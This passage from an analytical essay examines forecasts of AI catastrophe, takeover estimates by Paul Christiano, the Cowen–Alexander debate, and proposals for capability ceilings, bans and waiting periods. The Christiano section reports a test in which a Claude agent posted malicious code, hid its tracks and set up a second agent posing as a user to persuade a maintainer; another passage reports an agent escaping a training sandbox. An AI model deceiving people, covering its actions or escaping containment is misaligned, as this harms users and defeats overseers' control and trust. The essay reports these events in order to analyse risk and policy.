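AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters much more than the experts. If someone had trusted the two groups equally, the Olympiad result alone should have raised their confidence in the experts' view of AI progress from 50 to about 79 percent, because 8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3) is about 0.79. They shouldn't multiply all four results together as if they were independent, though, because one unexpectedly fast period of progress probably explains them all.

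Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, experts more so. For example, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than if they had simply assumed that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

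The superforecasters' failed forecasts of how fast AI would improve don't show that they were also wrong about extinction. Even if they had been certain in 2022 that general AI would arrive by 2070, they would have put the probability of extinction at only 1 percent, based on their conditional estimate. Their remaining disagreement with the experts was about how dangerous such AI would be, which scores on a mathematics test can't settle.

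The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant, so the results give no reason to favor the forecasts of either the more worried or the less worried participants. However, many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, so this is a weak test of whether people who understand AI progress also understand its dangers.

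Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous open questions in mathematics, during the year. In November, a proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A year earlier, experts on the LEAP panel had been badly divided. A quarter of them gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

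In a LEAP survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert expected AI's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon nearly that long, 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Panels and surveys in 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on that survey, also shows that people do change their minds. Panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between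 the groups. Events during those nine months seem to have brought the groups closer together, which four months of debate had failed to do, although the question was about AI's importance and not its danger.

LEAP's next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about danger directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10 percent if it was rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 would still be just a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

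Alexander's warning about conditional questions applies to this comparison. Progress might be slow because governments had agreed on strict controls, which would also make AI safer, so the fivefold difference is not purely an effect of speed.

The superforecasters on the panel thought smaller AI disasters were likely. Their median probability was 70 percent for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public.

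Other surveys have produced very different numbers, partly because they asked different people.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI | about 50% |

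The figures for AI researchers and the Harvard audience come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes much of the difference between the two groups to the audience having chosen to attend. A minority of the researchers gave very high answers, which raised the group's mean to 16.2 percent, more than three times its median.

The AI safety leaders were attending a meeting about existential risk, so most had presumably decided that the risk was serious. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders*, one critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays promoting some of those ideas, and then asked for their opinions. An organizer replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays. Even within this group, individual estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

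The respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if human values still had a major influence after people as they exist today were gone. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give very different probabilities of catastrophe.

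Small changes in wording affect the results of surveys of AI researchers too. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2047. When the question was about full automation of labor, which sounds similar, the estimated date was more than 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

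Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could still support a slowdown.

### Christiano's warning

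On November 9, 2026, Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano has unusual standing on both sides of the argument about AI. He helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, later ran safety work for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

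In a takeover, as Christiano defines it, AI systems pursue their own goals and control events on Earth as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hopes governments will slow development, but thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high.

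A week later, speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers take no precautions that slow them down. Without a slowdown, he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply a better than 30 percent chance that a superintelligence built so soon would take over.

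Christiano's figures are for takeover rather than extinction, so they can't be compared directly with those from the 2022 tournament. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, and says it would end human self-determination even if they didn't. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, guesses in a passage quoted in the discussion of the *Survey of AI safety leaders* that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. If so, a 50% chance of takeover means about a one-in-eight chance of extinction.

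*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month. He also described a UK AI Security Institute test, recounted in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to complete a task. The agent then tried to cover its tracks and set up a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept the code. The mathematical results are evidence that AI is improving quickly, and the test is evidence that it will sometimes deceive people who get in its way. Neither shows how likely an AI would be to win a conflict with humanity, so Christiano's estimate of that is a judgment.

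His forecast can be checked soon. Suppose someone trusts Christiano's forecast of 50 percent and a rival forecast of 1 percent equally. If three years pass at full speed without a takeover, their trust in Christiano's forecast should fall from 50 percent to about 34 percent. After only one year without a takeover, it should fall to about 48 percent, if the two forecasts for that year were 10 percent and 1 percent. If governments slow AI down, the condition for Christiano's forecast will not be met, and nobody will be able to check it.

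### Whether 20 percent means anything

We can trust weather forecasters when they say "20 percent" because it rains on about a fifth of the days when they say it. Forecasts on other subjects can pass the same test. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions in which the forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, though some highly consequential subjects showed systematic bias. But those forecasts reached at most a few years ahead. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because the test requires many outcomes and humanity can go extinct only once.

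One side of the dispute concludes that such a number looks precise but expresses ignorance. The estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01 percent (the AI scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Yampolskiy). People with the same public evidence wouldn't differ ten-thousandfold if that evidence settled much. The answers also depend on who is asked and how, and the groups' estimates did not converge after months of argument. Karger and colleagues themselves acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict unprecedented events.

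A good record of predicting AI's abilities may not help someone predict a catastrophe either, because whether one happens depends partly on what governments do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted technical progress well did much worse on politics and culture, and that these will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

Defenders of these estimates reply that every probability expresses some ignorance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* distinguishes chance in the world from gaps in a forecaster's knowledge. It suggests that questions about general AI may involve almost no chance, so someone who understood AI and economics well enough could be nearly certain of the answers. On this view, an estimate of 20 percent can reasonably summarize partial knowledge, just as a doctor can give odds on a diagnosis although the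 patient either has the disease or doesn't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that no objective probability is available but argues that subjective estimates still help people set priorities.

Both sides have a point, because the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and another is bent in an unknown way and has never been tossed. A forecaster might give each a 50 percent chance of heads on the next toss. If both then land heads ten times in a row, the forecaster should hardly change the first estimate but should raise the second to about 92 percent, if every degree of bias seemed equally likely beforehand.

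Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are like the estimate for the bent coin. They can be honest and even useful, but they should change a lot when good evidence arrives. The tournament's participants changed their estimates very little, which is a bad sign. They may have heard no good new evidence in those four months, but with so little to go on, they should also have learned something from other thoughtful people disagreeing with them.

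The comparisons within the surveys are probably more reliable than the probabilities, because forecasters can judge one risk to be greater than another without knowing whether the true figure is 1 percent or 20. Every group of forecasters thought the danger would be greater if AI advanced quickly, and the superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction by 2100. These judgments could still be wrong, since they depend on the same untested ideas about advanced AI.

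Some decisions only require ranking the risks. When Hadshar and the institute's other researchers asked both groups in the 2022 tournament how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the probability of extinction differed eightfold. Asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in their final answers. Stopping AI development would cost far more than either sum, and the difference between estimates of 0.38 percent and 20 percent could matter a great deal to that decision.

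## Whether an unpredictable future calls for restraint: Cowen, Alexander and Altman

Some people recommend a policy on AI without quantifying the danger. In March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, the economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do to the world and that people should go ahead with it. In December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he could not confidently predict anything about 2029, and he wants to limit how intelligent AI is allowed to become. Cowen and Altman start from nearly the same premise but recommend opposite policies, so they must disagree about something else.

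### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen wrote that nearly all living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history". Their country's dominance had kept them fairly safe, and technology had not changed radically. He thought AI was about to bring radical technological change, and that events in Ukraine or Taiwan might make Americans less safe.

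Cowen compared AI to the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what printing would bring. Its effects included the scientific revolution and, arguably, the wars of religion and the influence of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thought anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. He concluded that "radical agnosticism" is the right response to forecasts of extinction, because every specific scenario is unlikely.

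He also explained why thoughtful people talk themselves into expecting doom. Destruction takes one sentence to describe, while a working society with advanced AI has countless details that must fit together, so people who reason from scratch grow gloomier the longer they continue. This is a fair warning about a bias, but destruction is easy to describe partly because it is easy to cause, as when a building that took years to put up is knocked down in an afternoon.

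The comparison with printing has two weaknesses. People can look back only on technologies they survived, so a record without extinctions is less reassuring than it seems. Printing also shows how hard it is to foresee a technology's long-run effects on society, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that a particular kind of machine will fail. An engineer can warn that a reactor may melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society.

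Cowen's best argument answers an objection he raised himself, that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that the old stability is ending anyway, so people can only choose between uncertain futures. The one with AI at least offers cheap intelligence, which might help against other existential risks. He also argued that if America waited, China might build the technology instead, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. He still supported research on making AI safe and had funded some of it.

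That argument compares the alternatives, as a decision requires, but it depends on forecasts. Cowen expected AI to do considerably more good than bad, rivals to keep developing it, and American dominance to last a little longer. Someone who took radical agnosticism literally could not make these forecasts, and would have no reason to steer in either direction, as Bostrom pointed out in 1998. Cowen accepted that people can predict the short term imperfectly, so he was relying on weak unpredictability.

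### Alexander's alien starship

Scott Alexander answered in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that something will be fine because nobody knows how it will go. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long starship on its way to Earth. People would have reason to worry even though nobody could predict what would happen.

Alexander was not sure what Cowen's argument was, so he considered several versions. Perhaps Cowen meant that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, so it will probably survive the next one. Alexander countered that about a dozen times in human ancestry a more intelligent species has replaced an earlier one, and the earlier one died out every time. The first count suggests a risk near zero and the second a risk near 100 percent. Choosing between them depends on whether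 AI is more like an invention or more like a species, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures and so deserves about 1 percent. In his starship example, Alexander listed aliens who want to study people, convert them or buy uranium. Adding more stories to the list would lower the calculated danger, even though we would know no more about the aliens. Nielsen's definition of predictability raised the same problem.

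Alexander also considered whether Cowen was treating an unproven danger as nonexistent. He recalled doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had studied whether it did.

Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. He argued that someone completely uncertain about a statement should give it 50 percent, and that any other figure requires a specific argument. But this rule has the same fault he had just found in counting scenarios. A person who knows nothing about bloxors would have to give 50 percent to both "all bloxors are greeblic" and "all bloxors are greeblic and heavy", even though the second requires more to be true. Alexander doesn't need the rule to answer Cowen, because he only has to show that uncertainty is not evidence of safety.

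Alexander left Cowen's best argument unanswered. His long quotation from Cowen skips from the remark that AI risk should not impress anyone very much to "So we should take the plunge", omitting the plane, the end of stability and the rivalry with China, which are Cowen's reasons for going ahead. The starship analogy even supports Cowen in one respect, since the starship is coming whatever people do. AI arrives only if people build it, so their real disagreement is over whether anyone could stop or slow that work, and what would be lost by doing so.

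Cowen's later answers concentrated on the drawbacks of restraint. In May 2023, according to the summary of EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that people who expect AI to destroy humanity needed a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of an uncertain risk. In a later interview quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had "never been convinced" that AI will rise up and destroy the world. A stronger state is a real drawback of restraint, but demanding a convincing case from only one side assumes that going ahead is safe until someone shows otherwise, an assumption Alexander had attacked.

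### Equal uncertainty, different choices

Two people can agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a new kind of AI even odds of turning out well or badly. They score a good result as 100 and never building the AI as 0. They can build it now, or wait five years while researchers find out which result to expect, then build it only if they expect a good one.

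| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if it goes badly | 200, because nobody can undo the damage | 20, because people can repair most of it |
| Cost of waiting | 5 | 30, from delayed cures and rivals pulling ahead |
| Value of building now | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50 | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 |
| Value of waiting | 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 | 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 |

Ana waits and Ben builds. Waiting is better whenever the harm from delay is less than the probability of a bad result multiplied by the loss it would cause. Ana puts that loss at 100 and Ben puts it at 10. Ben would change his mind if he accepted either Ana's figure for the loss or her figure for the harm from delay. Ana would change hers only if she accepted both of Ben's figures.

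Cowen's point about rivals weakens the case for waiting. If there is a 90 percent chance that someone else builds a bad AI during the five years, waiting prevents only a tenth of the expected loss. That leaves a benefit of 10 for Ana, which is still more than the 5 she loses by waiting but less than the 30 Ben loses.

The example also assumes that researchers would learn something from five years of work. If they still couldn't tell which result to expect, Ben would build the AI anyway, but Ana would do best never to build it, since 0 is better than −50. She would then be arguing for a ban rather than a delay.

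### From a gentle singularity to a ceiling

Altman has favored limits before. In 2023 he and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that leading companies might agree to limit how fast their models' intelligence grows, as DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* reported. They also proposed an international agency like the one for nuclear energy.

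Altman sounded much more relaxed in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He took the view of the astronaut falling into the black hole, while most writers who use this image take that of the distant observers. He wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", which is true anywhere on an exponential curve. He expected people to get used to each new wonder.

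Altman wanted developers to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI would reliably do what people want over the long term. After that, he wanted superintelligence to be cheap and widely available, and he proposed no limit on it. He found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, but thought that most of the path ahead was "now lit". He also correctly predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find novel insights.

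By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was arguing that methods for aligning and monitoring AI were too weak for companies to keep scaling up at full speed for long, according to The Rundown AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

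On November 30 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and show that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

Altman explained his reasons on a podcast released on December 6. According to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (2026), he called the need for a cap a regretful conclusion for a natural-born accelerationist. In Newsweek, Sanders quotes him as wanting a limit so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". According to a Chinese record of the conversation, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 quite accurately, and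 in 2020 they could still roughly make out 2025, but now he cannot see three years ahead.

Altman considers the future only partly unpredictable. In one interview, he called the order of coming inventions very unpredictable but the trend certain, and he forecast the end of the common cold and a large rise in the quality of life.

Vinge described a limit on prediction that people would run into, but Altman thinks they can postpone it by keeping AI close enough to human ability that they can understand it. AI could then be allowed to become more capable as people become smarter or as machines get better at explaining things. Lorrey had expected the limit to recede as people became more intelligent, and Altman would hold AI back until that happens.

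The proposal does not depend on a forecast that AI will turn hostile. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The chess example doesn't rule this out, because people can predict that a machine will reach its goal without controlling what else happens, as the air conditioner and the ozone layer showed.

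People can sometimes see a disaster coming and still be unable to stop it, so a ceiling is not enough without safeguards. Altman and Brockman ask for both a ceiling and safeguards.

### What people would have to measure

To apply such a ceiling, regulators would need to measure how capable an AI is, how capable people are, and how large a gap people can manage. OpenAI has proposed a measure only for the first. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. When the probabilities vary, the formula is

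perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Lower scores are better.

Perplexity does respond to progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) gives the figures behind METR's finding of a sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent.

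A regulator can't tell from those percentages what a model can do. Nobody knows in advance which new abilities a 14 percent improvement will bring, or which score corresponds to "slightly smarter than people". Testing people on the same text would not help much, because guessing the exact next word is a poor measure of human intelligence.

The measurements would also have to be comparable between companies. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on its own private code, which its competitors presumably cannot use. A shared ceiling would require a common text that no company had trained on and a common way of dividing it into words or characters.

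Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes Tenobrus of METR, who is unsure that perplexity is exactly right for pacing development. Tenobrus still prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

More importantly, perplexity describes only a single model before its later training. In the interview, Altman said AI could also be scaled up by having large groups of agents work together on one problem. Ten thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one copy, so a ceiling on perplexity would not limit this kind of scaling. Altman also conceded that AI with only human-level intelligence could cause serious accidents.

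If the aim is to keep making good predictions, regulators could have forecasters write down what each new model will be able to do before anyone tests it, and treat a drop in their accuracy as a reason to stop. But current models might already fail this test, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised leading forecasters and Altman himself said that almost nobody had expected the year's progress in mathematics. He must either want to limit AI to a level below the best existing models or mean something looser by "good predictions".

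OpenAI proposes a looser test for the first threshold, based on whether people can still monitor what models do. Even that limit may be close, since the UK AI Security Institute has found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is true of its present form, because a limit cannot constrain companies until someone sets it. Altman says he is discussing the details with other companies and is fairly optimistic that they will agree.

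### A ban, a lawsuit and a waiting period

Other proposals depend more directly on expecting a disaster. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

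A ban with no threshold for lifting it makes sense if superintelligence would probably be disastrous, or if, as in Ana's case, waiting would not show anyone how to make it safe. Such a ban has its own measurement problem, because legislators must list the traits of a machine that does not exist. In November, Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that the bill would cover AI that people already use.

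The nonprofit Public Citizen and other plaintiffs sued five AI developers in San Francisco on November 12, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and citing company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that the danger is serious enough to justify a halt. The leaders' warnings don't predict that a catastrophe will happen, but they will make it awkward for the developers to call the danger imaginary.

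Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the risk of disaster depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) criticizes people who imagine building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". He rejects a ban but wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, and that let governments block risky training. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

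Anthropic has begun with its own 14-day wait. It is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

A waiting period can slow an intelligence explosion but cannot stop one, so Amodei's comparison of it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor is inexact. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each split atom causes fewer others to split. In the chain reaction described earlier, this would mean lowering k, the number of further improvements that each improvement produces. A waiting period leaves k unchanged and only lengthens the time between generations.

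Amodei's proposal may not delay superintelligence by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. Even if the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, a company would have to wait almost six months after each AI model to gain one year. These results depend on a forecast of a process nobody has observed, but the reason for the short delay is easy to believe.

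Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses unpredictability to argue for stopping altogether. He imagines driving at 90 kilometers an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see, and says the driver needs to stop the car. Amodei had seemed to suggest slowing to 50, and the 14-day wait made Häggström think the real figure was 85.

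Whether he is right depends on how thick the fog is. On a dry road, with one second to react, a car needs about 28 meters to stop from 50 kilometers an hour and about 63 meters from 85. A driver who can see 40 meters ahead can therefore stop in time at 50 but not at 85, and one who can see only an arm's length is not safe at either speed. Similarly, Amodei's plan works only if the future is predictable enough for a few months of testing to reveal the danger. Cowen could add that stopping one car will not stop the others racing toward the same place.

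Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with Amodei about how long the testing would take. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

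### Whether the rules protect the companies that propose them

The companies asking for limits also lead the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked for a slowdown, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain.

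David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, responded to that essay in September. He thinks companies that want to slow down should do so without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would discipline companies through product liability instead of government approval. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

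Liability makes sense if Ben is right that people can repair most damage and a company can pay for it. It gives too little protection if Ana is right, because nobody can sue after an extinction and no company can pay more than it owns. Asking individual companies to slow down while others continue also doesn't address OpenAI's argument that careful developers would fall behind careless ones.

The objection about incumbents applies more to some rules than to others. Suppose a required audit costs $10 million. That is less than a tenth of a percent of the $17 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, but half the annual revenue of a company that brings in $20 million a year. Audits and approvals can therefore keep small competitors out. A ceiling holds back the leader most at first, because the leader has to stop while others catch up. Later it could protect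 all the companies at the ceiling from a newcomer with a better method.

Investors do not seem to have expected Anthropic's waiting period to hurt the company. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the wait, though other news may have contributed. The delay was only 14 days long and left Anthropic free to keep working with its previous model, so it was never likely to cost the company much.
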